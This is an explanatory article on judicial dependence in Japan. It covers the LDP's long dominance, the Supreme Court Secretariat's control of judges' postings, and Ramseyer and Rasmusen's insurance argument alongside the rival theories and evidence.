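# Dominant parties that keep courts weak: Japan's Liberal Democratic Party and judicial dependence

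## Japan's courts and the Liberal Democratic Party

Japan has a single national court system, with a Supreme Court of fifteen justices above high, district, family and summary courts. The system dates from 1947, when the postwar constitution took effect. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has governed almost continuously since 1955. In that time judges have seldom ruled against the government on politically important questions, such as whether Japan may keep armed forces or whether parliamentary seats are allocated fairly. Legal scholars have debated the reasons since the 1990s.

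On paper, Japanese judges have about as much protection from politicians as American federal judges, so the formal rules do not explain judicial dependence in Japan. Neither government may cut a sitting judge's pay, and removing a judge requires an impeachment or, in Japan, a court's finding that the judge is unfit to serve. Japan's constitution also expressly promises judicial independence, which the American one does not. Japanese judges are less protected mainly in tenure, since lower-court judges serve ten years at a time while American federal judges serve for life.

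Judicial independence means judges' freedom to decide cases against the government's wishes without suffering for it. The independence judges have in practice (actual independence) can differ from what the law promises (formal independence) without anyone announcing it. In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) remark that modern governments all say they favour independent courts and collect no data that would show otherwise. J. Mark Ramseyer, a Harvard law professor, and Eric Rasmusen, an economist, wrote a long series of studies of Japanese judges together.

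Independence matters most where courts have judicial review, the power to set aside laws or official acts as unconstitutional. Japanese courts have this power, but the Supreme Court has used it against only a handful of statutes. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the Supreme Court's caution is easy to explain, because LDP governments had recently appointed almost all of its justices. They find the lower courts harder to explain. Lower-court judges join straight from legal training, when nobody can predict their politics decades later, so one would expect a fair number to turn out unsympathetic to the government and rule against it.

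*The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (Ramseyer 1994) suggests that politicians who may lose the next election have more reason to leave judges alone than a dominant party does. A dominant party wins free elections so regularly that it expects to stay in office. Testing this idea on Japan requires knowing what the law lets a government do to a judge and how secure the LDP was.

### The constitution and the Supreme Court

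The main provisions stand in the constitution's chapter on the judiciary, here in the wording of Japanese Law Translation's *The Constitution of Japan* (1946), the government's English version:

- Under Article 76 the Supreme Court and the lower courts hold the whole judicial power. No executive body may have the final say in a case. All judges are "independent in the exercise of their conscience" and answer only to the constitution and the laws.
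- Under Article 78 a judge loses office only through public impeachment or a judicial declaration of mental or physical incompetence. No executive body may discipline a judge. Members of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, make up the impeachment court.
- Under Article 80 the Cabinet appoints lower-court judges from a list of the Supreme Court's nominees, for renewable terms of ten years. Nobody may reduce their pay during a term.
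- Under Article 81 the Supreme Court has the last word on whether any law, order, regulation or official act is constitutional.

Article 79 covers the justices. The Cabinet appoints fourteen of them directly and designates the Chief Justice, whom the Emperor then formally appoints. The Diet has no vote on these choices. An ordinary statute, the *Court Act* (1947, English version from Japanese Law Translation), sets further limits. A justice must be at least forty years old, and at least ten of the fifteen must have long experience as judges, prosecutors, attorneys or law professors. All justices retire at 70.

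The Cabinet usually appoints justices close to the retirement age of 70. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2005), in *The Case for Managed Judges*, a draft article on the courts after 1993, put the usual age at appointment at about 64, which leaves a justice about six years on the bench. Seats therefore fall vacant often. Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister in 2001, filled eight of the fifteen within two years. By custom, however, LDP prime ministers generally replaced a judge with a judge, a prosecutor with a prosecutor and a practising lawyer with another. Five career judges in a row held one seat between 1973 and 1997, the last four from the Tokyo High Court.

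Voters can also dismiss a justice by majority vote at the first general election after the justice's appointment, and again at the first general election after ten years have passed. Ramseyer and Rasmusen report that voters have never come close to dismissing a justice, and that the second vote rarely takes place because justices join the court so late in life.

The constitution leaves the number of Supreme Court justices and their retirement age to ordinary legislation. A government with a majority in the Diet could in principle add seats, as the US Congress can, or make justices retire earlier. No government has changed the number of justices from the fifteen set in 1947. Vacancies are frequent enough that a party that stays in office chooses the whole bench within a few years without changing the law.

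### Who decides where a judge sits

The Cabinet has less direct control over the lower courts, because it can appoint only people whom the Supreme Court has nominated. Once judges are appointed, the Supreme Court controls their careers. Under the Court Act (Japanese Law Translation text), it assigns them to their posts. Its fifteen justices decide administrative matters together in a judicial assembly, under the Chief Justice's general supervision. The General Secretariat, the Court's administrative office, handles the daily work, and its Secretary General reports to the Chief Justice.

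Career judges staff the Secretariat, and the ablest of them tend to return to the Supreme Court later as justices. Ramseyer and Rasmusen counted twenty justices who had come up from the lower courts since 1983. Seven had been Secretary General, nine had worked in the Secretariat in another post, and four had never worked there. Every Chief Justice since 1983 had worked there. No minister or party official holds any of these posts. The LDP's only formal means of influence was the Cabinet's choice of justices, and scholars disagree mainly about how much influence this gave the party.

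The Court Act forbids transferring judges against their will, so a judge can legally refuse a move and keep the same post and salary. But neither the constitution nor the Court Act entitles a judge to a raise or a better court, and at the end of ten years the Act provides only that a judge "may be reappointed". The Secretariat is therefore free to decide what the judge gets next, which is probably why the rule against forced transfers has done so little to slow the rotation of judges.

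### A judge's career

Japan has a career judiciary, which hires judges young and promotes them through a hierarchy. Ramseyer and Rasmusen call such courts "managed". Outside the United States, they are far more common than the American practice of appointing experienced lawyers for life. Unlike many other countries with career judiciaries, Japan has no separate constitutional court for political disputes, so an ordinary district judge, perhaps due for a new posting within the year, may have to decide whether the country's military is lawful.

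To become a judge in Japan, a candidate must normally first pass a national examination. For many years only one to three per cent of candidates passed, and most future judges failed several times first. Those who pass train at the Supreme Court's Legal Training and Research Institute, and those who then become judges usually start as assistant judges in their late twenties. An assistant judge may not normally decide a case alone, and full judgeships are open only to people with ten years as an assistant judge or in another qualifying legal post.

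From then on the Secretariat moves each judge about every three years, often from one end of the country to the other. The official reasons are to train young judges, prevent corruption and even out the quality of provincial courts. Most judges want Tokyo, for its schools and universities as much as for its courts, and they also value time in the Secretariat or teaching at the Institute. They try to avoid branch offices, which are mostly in smaller cities and have only one or a few judges. After about 22 years a judge can expect a *sokatsu* posting, which includes personnel duties in a local court. Some later become chief judge of a district court, and the most successful become chief judge of a high court. Salaries vary widely, and the Secretariat decides how fast each judge moves up the pay scale.

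Keiichi Konagamitsu, whom Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe as a moderately successful judge, is an example. He was born in 1936 in Fukuoka, a provincial city in the south, and studied at Kyoto University, which usually ranks second in the country. He entered the Institute in 1963, probably after failing its entrance examination five times, and went to the district court in Okayama in 1965. The Secretariat reserved the Tokyo District Court for the recruits it thought most promising. Among new judges in 1968, 55 per cent of those from Kyoto University started there, against 7 per cent of those from universities other than Kyoto and Tokyo. Konagamitsu reached the Tokyo court on his second posting, after three years in Okayama. He then spent three years in Niigata, on the northern coast, and four more in Tokyo, before moving home to Fukuoka at 42. Apart from a few years teaching at the Institute,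 he spent most of the rest of his career there. He was chief judge of the Fukuoka District Court for eighteen months and retired in 2001 at 65, the age limit.

Based on those dates, his ten-year terms would have run out in 1975, 1985 and 1995, and the Secretariat reappointed him each time, as it does almost all judges. His move to Fukuoka also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to interpret a list of postings. Most ambitious judges would see leaving Tokyo for good as a setback, but he came from Fukuoka and may have wanted to return.

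Lower-court judges can rarely build a public reputation through their opinions. Three judges hear most trials, and all of them sign the judgment. The law keeps their votes secret, so outsiders cannot tell who dissented, whereas Supreme Court justices must each state an opinion. Lower-court judges' advancement therefore depends heavily on what senior colleagues think of them.

Scholars on both sides accept most of this description. Haley (2003), a specialist in Japanese law, wrote an essay describing the judiciary's "exemplary features", but by Ramseyer and Rasmusen's account he does not dispute their picture of the institutions. He objects to their claim that the career system carried the LDP's political wishes down to individual judges. Ramseyer himself, in *The Japanese Judiciary* (2019), calls the courts largely honest and meritocratic, and holds that the Secretariat mostly uses its power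 to reward good work.

### The LDP in and out of office

The party's hold on government has been long, with two real breaks:

- 1955: The Liberal Party and the Japan Democratic Party merge on 15 November to form the LDP, which governs without interruption until 1993.
- 1989: The LDP loses its majority in the upper house, the House of Councillors, for the first time.
- 1993: Ichiro Ozawa, a faction leader, engineers a no-confidence vote and leaves the party. The LDP falls short of a majority in the July election for the lower house, the House of Representatives, and a coalition of other parties takes office under Morihiro Hosokawa.
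- 1994: After about ten months in opposition the LDP returns to government beside its old rivals, the Socialists, with the Socialist Tomiichi Murayama as prime minister.
- 1996: The LDP recovers the prime ministership and, after that year's election, governs alone without quite holding a majority. From 1999 it governs with Komeito, a smaller party.
- 2009: The Democratic Party of Japan wins 308 lower-house seats and puts the LDP out of office.
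- 2012: The LDP and Komeito return to power under Shinzo Abe.
- 2024: The two parties lose their lower-house majority but stay in office as a minority government.
- 2025: They lose the upper house as well. In October Komeito leaves the coalition after Sanae Takaichi becomes LDP leader, and the LDP allies itself with the Japan Innovation Party.
- 2026: On 8 February the LDP wins 316 of the 465 lower-house seats.

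The 2026 figure includes one candidate whom the party endorsed only after his election, as The Japan News reported in *LDP Sweeps Lower House in Historic Rebound* (2026). The LDP is the first party since the war to hold two-thirds of the lower house on its own, and the Japan Innovation Party's 36 seats bring the coalition to 352. The LDP's previous best was 304 seats, in 1986, according to Nippon.com's *A Landslide for Takaichi’s LDP* (2026). The coalition was still in office at the start of December 2026, when the lower house passed a bill to cut its own seats, as Nippon.com reported in *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session* (2026).

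The coalition's two-thirds majority in the lower house lets it pass ordinary laws, including amendments to the Court Act, over the upper house's objection. Changing the constitutional guarantees is harder because it takes two-thirds of all members in each house and then a referendum, and the February election left the coalition in a minority in the upper house.

The LDP has spent about four of its 71 years out of government, in two periods, but its leaders' expectations matter more to the dispute over the courts than that total. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that from 1955 to 1993 those leaders could reasonably expect to keep winning. Defeat was always possible, but the loss in 1993 was a surprise that grew out of a quarrel inside the party. Takaichi's landslide is weaker evidence of that kind of security than the 38 unbroken years before 1993, because only weeks earlier her party could not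 command a majority in either house.

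## Ramseyer's argument: why a party sure of winning keeps courts dependent

Ramseyer sees judges as people who work for politicians, a starting point he and Rasmusen set out in their 2001 article. Voters elect politicians to deliver policies, and the politicians hire other people, mostly bureaucrats, to carry them out. Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it for them the agent. Because agents may have aims of their own, politicians watch their bureaucrats and discipline those who stray, within civil service laws that the politicians themselves pass. They tolerate some disobedience because preventing all of it would take more effort than it is worth.

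Ramseyer also treats judges as agents of the politicians. Judges apply the politicians' laws, but an independent judge can also frustrate the politicians by setting a law aside or ordering a ministry to stop a project. It is therefore puzzling that some governments supervise tax officials closely but leave judges alone, and that voters re-elect politicians who let judges block the policies the voters chose.

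Ramseyer explains why some governments tolerate this and others do not by what politicians expect from later elections. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Independent judges will sometimes rule against the government's policies, so a governing party pays a price for them.
2. The same judges will sometimes rule against the other side's policies when the other side governs, so they protect a party in opposition.
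3. A party therefore pays for independent courts in the years when it governs and benefits from them only in the years when it does not.
4. It will accept them only if it expects to be out of office often enough for the protection to be worth the price.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen put the politician's worry in one line: "What they now do to the opposition, the opposition may do to them later."

According to the American constitutional law scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002), Ramseyer holds that politicians prefer independent courts when they expect further elections and think they are likely to lose them. Otherwise they prefer dependent courts, which they can use to get the policies they want. Ginsburg calls the expectation of further elections the constitutional condition and the expectation of defeat the political condition.

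In Ramseyer's argument, politicians have reason to keep courts independent only if they expect elections to continue and think they might lose them. A ruler who plans to abolish elections doesn't expect to be in opposition under a lawful successor, so he gains nothing from judges who would restrain one. If he does fall, it will probably be to a coup, and a court order would do little to protect him from soldiers. The LDP's leaders expected elections to continue but also expected to win them, so only the prospect of losing was missing.

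A party need not be "likely to lose," as Ginsburg puts it, for the argument to hold. Few parties are certain to win or lose, and even a modest risk of losing may give a party enough reason to support independent courts if they would be valuable to it in opposition.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a party is out of office in any given year. Let *c* be what independent courts cost it in a year of governing, through policies that judges block or delay. Let *b* be what independent courts are worth to it in a year of opposition. On average, independence then costs the party (1 − *p*)·*c* a year and brings it *p*·*b* a year. It pays when

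*p*·*b* > (1 − *p*)·*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, protection in opposition is worth three times as much as a free hand in government, and the threshold is 1/4. A party then gains from independent courts if it expects to spend more than one year in four out of office, and loses from them if it expects to spend less. If *b* is 30, because the party expects to suffer badly under its rivals, the threshold falls to 1/31, or about 3 per cent.

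These figures hold only if the rivals leave the courts alone once in office. If the rivals leave them alone only half the time, the protection is worth half as much, and the risk of defeat must be higher before the party will accept independent courts.

| Benefit in opposition (*b*), with *c* = 1 | Rivals always respect the courts | Rivals respect the courts half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
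| 30 | about 3% | about 6% |

The LDP has been out of office for about four of its 71 years, or nearly 6 per cent. That is far too little to make independent courts worthwhile if *b* is 3, but it is enough if *b* is 30 and the party's rivals respect the courts. So a long record of winning does not show that a party was better off with dependent courts unless we also assume that defeat would not have been a disaster for it, or that its leaders thought defeat almost impossible. Ramseyer and Rasmusen rely mainly on the second assumption, which the LDP's unbroken run in government until 1993 supports.

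Nobody has measured *b* or *c* for the LDP, and *c* is hard even to guess. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that most lawsuits concern matters such as traffic accidents and debts, in which no government has a stake. That suggests a small *c*. But a few cases mattered a great deal, such as those challenging an allocation of parliamentary seats that favoured the LDP. A judge who struck down the allocation would have blocked a policy and also made the party likelier to lose the next election. Independent courts can therefore raise *p* as well as *c* for a dominant party, which gives it a further motive to control them.

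The example also leaves out timing. Independent judges constrain a governing party immediately, but the party benefits from them only after it loses power, which may be many years away. Politicians who care more about this year than about the next decade will therefore favor independent courts only at a higher risk of defeat than the table gives.

### Why the rivals would hold back

The difference between the table's two columns depends on how the rivals behave, which may depend on what the governing party does now. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001) build on this point in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* They use the theory of repeated games, which studies players who meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's earlier actions. In their "alternating-parties" explanation, each party leaves the courts independent while it governs only as long as the other party does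 the same. They use it to account for the differences between Japan in the 1920s, Japan from 1950 to 1990 and the US federal judiciary.

The example extends to this case. Suppose there are two parties, and that a single attack on the courts ends judicial independence for good. A government that attacks them saves *c* this year. A government that holds back pays *c* this year, but it preserves an arrangement whose average value to it in each later year is *p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*c*. Let *d* be the weight the party gives to next year compared with this year, so that *d* = 0.9 means next year counts for 90 per cent as much. Adding up all the later years, holding back pays when

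*d* / (1 − *d*) × [*p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*c*] > *c*.

Suppose again that *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. If the parties are evenly matched, the expression in square brackets equals 1, and any *d* above one half is enough, so even rather short-sighted politicians would leave the judges alone. If the governing party expects to be out of office only 30 per cent of the time, the expression falls to 0.2 and *d* has to exceed 5/6. At 25 per cent it is zero, and no amount of patience will make restraint worthwhile. Real governments usually last several years, which delays the benefit of restraint and so requires still more patience.

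In a two-party system, if the stronger party expects to be out of office 10 per cent of the time, the weaker one expects to be out 90 per cent of the time and would want independent courts. Its preference makes no difference, because it is rarely in power to act on it. Judicial independence therefore depends on the stronger party, and with these numbers it survives only if each party expects to govern between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

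Between 1955 and 1993, the LDP's rivals could not threaten it with retaliation because they never governed. Patience helps judges only if it makes politicians give weight to a future defeat. The LDP's leaders may well have been patient, as a party that plans to govern for decades has reason to be, but they did not expect to lose.

Both parties can gain from independent courts only if *b* is greater than *c*, that is, if protection in opposition matters more than freedom in government. If the two were equal, whatever one party gained the other would lose, and they would have no reason to agree. One plausible reason a party would value a year's protection more than a year's freedom is that parties are risk-averse, meaning that they will give up some of the best outcomes to avoid the worst. Ginsburg's example is a party that would rather be sure of governing for one year than have a one-in-four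 chance of governing for four.

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, makes risk aversion central. Matthew Stephenson, a legal scholar, regards an independent court as a device by which competing parties enforce restraint on each other. With a formal model he derives three conditions under which the parties will go on supporting it:

- Political competition must be strong enough. In the worked example, this keeps *p* from being very small for either party.
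- Judges' rulings must be moderate. Judges who often overturn major policies raise *c* for every government, and if *c* rose to 3 in the example, the two parties would have nothing left to gain from restraint.
- The parties must be both risk-averse and forward-looking, which corresponds to a high *b* and a high *d*.

Stephenson also ran what he calls a preliminary empirical test, which confirmed his main hypotheses. His condition about moderate rulings matters for interpreting Japan, because judges who are moderate to keep politicians' support will rarely rule against the government, even if nobody has punished any judge. A low number of anti-government rulings is therefore consistent with both independent but careful courts and courts that a party controls.

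### Insurance for constitution makers

Ginsburg turned the argument into a theory of how constitutions come about. He and others call it the insurance theory, the view that politicians accept independent courts as protection for when they are out of power.

He describes making a constitution as a two-stage game. Politicians first design the institutions, then fight an election under the new rules, with a result that depends partly on chance. A party that expects to lose wants strong judicial review because judges will be one of the few checks on the winners, while a party that expects to win would rather not have that check. In Ginsburg's inequality, the designers will adopt judicial review if the probability of losing, multiplied by the average cost of losing, exceeds the agency costs of judicial review. Agency costs are the harm to the designers from judges pursuing their own aims. These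 costs fall if the designers expect the judges to be loyal to them, so a party that can fill the court with friends has more reason to create it.

Judicial review has two further attractions as insurance. It costs less than a second chamber of parliament, which might also protect minorities but needs many more members than a court. It can also make agreement possible, because drafters who fear being shut out of power may refuse a constitution that does not protect them afterwards. Even incomplete protection can be worth having. Ginsburg observes that people buy insurance even though insurance companies sometimes go bankrupt.

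One objection is that the winners could abolish the court or bend it to their will. Ginsburg replies that constitutions are hard to amend and that manipulating a constitutional court is politically damaging. This reply is reasonable for a court's existence and formal powers but less convincing for the treatment of individual judges, because a party that wanted compliant judges in Japan could have worked through promotions and postings without changing the constitution.

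Ginsburg's theory also does little to explain how Japan acquired its courts. American officials drafted the constitution during the postwar occupation, and it took effect eight years before the LDP was founded. Ramseyer's version suits Japan better because it concerns what politicians do year after year with courts they already have.

### Other reasons to leave judges alone

In its strongest form, Ramseyer's argument implies that a party sure of winning has no reason to grant judges independence. This would follow if politicians gained nothing from independent courts except protection when out of power. Other scholars have proposed several other benefits, some of which do not depend on losing elections.

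William Landes and Richard Posner's *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975) gives the best-known explanation of how politicians can gain from independent courts while still in office. It treats laws as something politicians supply to interest groups in exchange for support. A group will offer more for a law it expects to last, so politicians gain more from passing a law if independent judges will go on enforcing it as its makers intended. Judicial independence makes the politicians' promise a credible commitment, one that others can rely on because the politicians have given up the means of breaking it. Even a party that never expects to lose could use such a commitment, since its supporters might fear that the party itself will change its mind.

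Critics point out that a later parliament can escape an old bargain without the judges' help by repealing the law. It also now controls the judges' salaries and budget. Ginsburg concludes that independent courts can stop government agencies from ignoring a bargain but cannot by themselves stop a legislature from cancelling it. Ramseyer and Rasmusen add that the theory requires judges to read laws as the original lawmakers meant them, rather than as the current ones would like. They note that empirical studies tend not to find that judges do so.

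Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that the LDP could make its promises credible without the courts. Senior politicians from safe districts ran the party and controlled its policies. They received enormous sums of money, some of it illegal, and earned far more as party leaders than they could have elsewhere. Because they expected this to continue, they had much to lose from a reputation for breaking promises.

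This reply has some force, and it rests on the same fact as the argument about elections. Security in office removes the need for insurance, but it also lengthens the period over which a good reputation is useful. Still, a reputation is a weaker guarantee than a credible commitment in the strict sense, because the leaders can still break their word and merely have a motive not to. That motive also depends on supporters being able to punish them. An industry that felt cheated by the LDP could withhold its money, but for most of this period it had no other party of government to turn to.

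Ginsburg noticed that the two theories lead to opposite predictions about large parties. If courts serve mainly as a commitment, a constitution should constrain the government more when one party is dominant, because smaller parties will refuse to join the bargain without a guarantee. If courts serve mainly as insurance, it should constrain the government less, because the dominant party expects to govern and wants few limits on its power. Using data from Eastern Europe, he compared several features of constitutional courts in eighteen countries with the size of the largest party in the legislature. Powerful and independent courts were more common where politics was divided or deadlocked, as the insurance theory implies. But the sample was small, and he measured only the design of courts on paper. Japan's judges also have strong protection on paper, so his result is weak evidence about whether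 a dominant party leaves such protections intact in practice.

Politicians may also want independent courts because citizens who sue the government reveal which bureaucrats are misbehaving. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared such complaints to fire alarms, because they spare politicians the work of monitoring bureaucrats themselves. If bureaucrats could pressure judges, they could keep these lawsuits from exposing them, so politicians have a reason to protect the judges.

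Ramseyer and Rasmusen answer that the LDP had its own way of learning about misconduct by officials. For decades, each district elected several members of the lower house, and each voter could vote for only one candidate. To win a majority, the LDP had to elect more than one member in most districts, so it had to divide its supporters among several of its own candidates. Each candidate built a personal support group, which handed out public spending and took up constituents' complaints about officials. A voter with a grievance could go to an LDP politician instead of a lawyer. Those who did sue over important matters may have come disproportionately from places that voted for other parties. Weak courts may even have helped the LDP, because they gave voters more reason to turn to its politicians.

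This account concerns the politicians' need for information. It fits a party with strong local organisations, but it would not apply to a dominant party that had lost touch with its voters.

In *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, the political scientist Keith Whittington lists reasons why elected officials may value courts that sometimes rule against them. One is that judges can decide questions that politicians would rather avoid. For instance, legislators who favour an unpopular outcome on civil rights can leave the matter to sympathetic judges and escape the voters' anger.

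Voters' anger is less dangerous to a party that is sure of winning, so such a party ought to benefit less from having judges settle divisive questions. Some benefit may remain, because a safe party can have members with unsafe seats. LDP candidates competed with one another for votes in the same districts, and an individual member might well have wanted a judge to settle a divisive question. Even so, the party would need judges who reached the outcome it privately wanted. Judges who feared for their careers could also have delivered that outcome, although voters would be less likely to believe that the judges had really made the decision themselves.

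Whittington also discusses James Rogers's idea that courts give legislators information. Legislators can only predict what a law will do, while judges see how it has affected the people in front of them. In the early nineteenth century, for example, the US Congress legislated in a hurry and often granted the same piece of western land twice, because it had forgotten the earlier grant or had no proper survey. The Supreme Court corrected these mistakes by protecting the earlier owners. Congress accepted that principle and frequently invited the Court to apply it by writing into its statutes that they did not affect existing claims.

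Independent judges can inform legislators about faults in laws. This benefit does not depend on elections, so it counts against the claim that a secure party has no reason to free its judges. But when a judge strikes down a law, legislators cannot always tell whether the judge found a fault in it or simply disliked it, so they must accept some hostile rulings to get the useful ones. Whittington notes that parliamentary committees and ministries can also supply information, which reduces the need for judges to do so. The LDP had ministries and its own support groups to draw on.

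Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, argues that elected officials who cannot carry out their whole programme may favour active review by a sympathetic court, which can remove obstacles created by other institutions. American presidents and congressional leaders often face such obstacles, including state governments. The LDP faced fewer, at least while it held majorities in both houses, and Japan has no states. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue in their 2005 draft that LDP leaders could pass a statute if they wanted a new legal rule, and that they wanted judges to administer the law efficiently and not interfere with government policy.

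Whittington adds that attacking judges uses up time and political capital and can split the majority's own coalition. Observers often blame President Franklin Roosevelt's failed plan to add justices to the US Supreme Court for splitting his coalition and derailing his legislation. In Whittington's model, a legislature moves against the courts only when the harm from unwelcome rulings exceeds the benefit of welcome ones plus the political damage from the attack. A dominant party might therefore tolerate judges who occasionally annoy it. His model mostly concerns open attacks, such as impeachment or cuts to a court's budget. A transfer to a provincial branch office is much less visible, so it probably does the party much less political damage.

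Together these objections weaken the claim that a secure party has *no* reason to accept independent judges, but not the more modest claim that it has less reason than a party that may soon be in opposition. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's own prediction is also comparative. Other things being equal, they expect courts to be less independent where the majority party can expect to keep winning and can make its promises credible and detect disobedient bureaucrats without independent courts.

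### How much losing hurts

The worked example gave very different thresholds for a *b* of 3 and a *b* of 30, yet most research on the insurance theory has looked only at the chance of losing. More recently, political scientists have tried to include the severity of the loss by distinguishing the probability of losing office, the damage a loss would do, and the premium, which is the restrictions that independent judges impose on a government while it is in power. A family's main earner and a single person without dependants may be equally likely to die this year, but the earner has far more reason to buy life insurance.

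Leaders who lose office may have their policies reversed, see their party shut out of power or go to prison. The researchers measured the danger to leaders themselves because it is the easiest of these risks to observe. For each democracy and year, they calculated the share of the country's leaders since the Second World War who had suffered imprisonment, exile or death after leaving office. In 1970 the share was over 60 per cent in Venezuela, 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and zero in India. At least one former leader had been imprisoned, exiled or killed in 43 per cent of all country-years, and in those the average share was about a third.

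They then multiplied two numbers to estimate a government's demand for insurance:

- an index of political competition between 0 and 1, which depends largely on how many seats the opposition holds in each house and how united it is
- one plus the share of former leaders punished

Adding one keeps demand from falling to zero just because no leader has yet come to harm. If the opposition holds no seats, demand is zero however earlier leaders were treated, because the government cannot expect to lose an election. A dominant party therefore scores low on this measure unless its country treats former leaders very harshly.

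The sample covers 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, with more than 2,200 country-years. The researchers measured actual independence with an existing index that combines eight indicators. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, and adjusted for national income and the age of the democracy. Judicial independence was higher when the demand for insurance had been higher, and so strong a pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.001, where *p* now means that probability).

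That comparison cannot rule out influence in the other direction, from the courts to the fate of former leaders. The researchers therefore looked for outside factors that might change the demand for insurance without directly affecting the courts. They used oil production, which gives governments money to spend without raising taxes and so helps them stay in office, and the share of former leaders punished in neighbouring countries. In a further version they added foreign aid, another source of untaxed money. In these estimates, moving from the lower quartile of demand (0.37) to the upper quartile (0.57) raised judicial independence by one standard deviation, about as much as Botswana's courts gained between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s.

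The result supports the insurance theory across many countries and decades, but two weaknesses make the size of the effect doubtful. Oil money and foreign aid can influence courts in other ways, for example when donors demand legal reforms. A statistical check for this gave a value of 0.08, close to the usual warning level of 0.05. The measure of punishment also counts every imprisoned former leader, whether or not the trial was fair. A country whose independent judges jail a corrupt ex-president therefore scores higher on the demand for insurance afterwards, which may explain some of the association.

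The researchers did not measure the premium and assumed it was the same everywhere. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest that the theory's prediction might even reverse where parties see each other as threats to their existence. A government that thinks judges have sided with the opposing party will see their independence as a danger rather than a protection.

*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, discusses new competitive regimes, where politicians in office may also prevent an independent judiciary from emerging because it would constrain them. A government that is about to lose may need favourable rulings on candidates, ballots or corruption charges more urgently, in which case *c* rises with *p*, whereas the worked example assumed that *c* stays the same. The risk of losing gives politicians a reason to accept independent judges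 only if they expect to survive a defeat and compete again.

Political competition can also affect courts without any politician wanting insurance. Boston et al. (2023) argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that a legislature that produces little policy leaves room for judges to make it and is badly placed to check them. Judges would therefore be freer in divided systems, where nobody can gather the votes to stop them. The LDP had a united majority for most of the years from 1955 to 1993, and its long tenure also let it choose almost every Supreme Court justice. The insurance explanation predicts deferential judges in Japan because the LDP had no motive to leave them alone, and this one predicts the same because the party had the means to restrain them.

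## The case that the party controlled judges through their careers

The formal rules gave the LDP little direct power over the lower courts. In *Japan's Political Marketplace* (1993), Ramseyer and the political scientist Frances Rosenbluth argued that the party instead controlled judges through their careers. In *Measuring Judicial Independence* (2003), which collects their statistical studies of the question, Ramseyer and Rasmusen claim that LDP prime ministers chose the people who ran the courts, and that those people gave better careers to judges whose rulings suited the party.

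### From the prime minister to a judge's next posting

Ramseyer and Rasmusen trace the party's influence through a chain of offices. The prime minister chooses the Chief Justice, the Chief Justice supervises the Secretary General, and the Secretary General's staff, the Secretariat, decide lower-court judges' postings and raises. They write that the Secretariat is to a Japanese judge what the Vatican is to an ambitious Catholic priest.

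A Chief Justice has no higher post to hope for and in practice keeps his job until he turns 70, so a prime minister cannot reward or punish him after appointing him. The prime minister has to pick someone who already agrees with him. The judges below the Chief Justice still have something to gain. The Secretary General may join the Supreme Court within a few years, the judges on his staff want to stay on the fast track, and the judges they assess want better postings and higher pay. The choice of Chief Justice can therefore affect more than 2,000 judges whom the prime minister has never met.

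The Chief Justice has usually worked in the Secretariat himself, so he knows how to use it. In *Skewed Incentives*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1999) contrast him with an elected minister, who may be only the nominal head of a bureaucracy he does not understand.

On this account, the LDP wanted only that judges keep their own politics out of their opinions and avoid invoking the constitution when doing so would offend the party. A judge could satisfy the party by applying statutes as written and leaving constitutional questions alone, as many cautious judges would have done anyway. This kind of control is easy to maintain and hard to prove because it seldom requires anyone to do something plainly improper.

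Ramseyer and Rasmusen concede that the prime minister's power was indirect and slow. He could appoint a Chief Justice but not fire one. The Chief Justice could hold back a promotion but could not punish a wayward judge immediately. They think this was enough because the LDP had time to wait for it to work.

### Why expected long rule made control cheap

A party that expects to keep winning has less reason to leave judges alone. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that this expectation also makes judges easier to control, starting with the choice of justices.

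A party that may lose the next election wants to appoint young justices, who can stay on the court while its rivals govern. American presidents choose justices with this in mind, as did Tetsu Katayama, the Socialist prime minister who appointed Japan's first postwar Supreme Court in 1947. Most of his fifteen justices were under 60. But a justice's views may change over a long career. Ramseyer and Rasmusen call this the Harry Blackmun problem, after a US Supreme Court justice who was appointed by a Republican president, Richard Nixon, and became one of the court's liberals. The LDP reduced this risk by appointing people close to retirement. It expected to fill the next vacancy itself, so it did not need younger justices to extend its influence by decades.

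Late appointment also has an innocent explanation, since people in a career judiciary reach its top posts in their sixties. By then they have long records that a prime minister can examine.

The LDP's long rule also affected what lower-court judges expected. A judge of 35 who moved every three years had about ten more postings before retirement at 65. If parties had alternated in office, a ruling that annoyed one government might have pleased the next. Ramseyer and Rasmusen imagine a judge who makes a bold ruling against the LDP, is sent briefly to provincial Tottori as punishment, and gets a seat on a high court when the left comes to power. Between 1955 and 1993, no judge could sensibly plan on such a change of government. The standards for promotion would probably be the same at all ten moves, so even a mild penalty was worth avoiding.

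Ramseyer and Rasmusen expect some lawyers with opposition sympathies to avoid the judiciary and choose politics, universities or private practice, where their opinions would harm their careers less. This self-selection would leave the Secretariat with fewer judges to discipline. It was far from complete in the 1960s, since roughly a third of each year's new assistant judges joined the Young Jurists League (YJL), a left-leaning lawyers' association. Self-selection probably became stronger after 1970, when law graduates could see what had happened to the League's members.

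### The good butler

Haley, who rejects this account, stresses that LDP politicians did not openly intervene in the courts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that a good English butler knew what his lord wanted and did it before being asked, and that the lord, who cared about results, was glad to leave him the details. In the same way, a prime minister who has chosen the right Chief Justice does not need to telephone him, and the Chief Justice does not need to tell a district judge how to decide a case.

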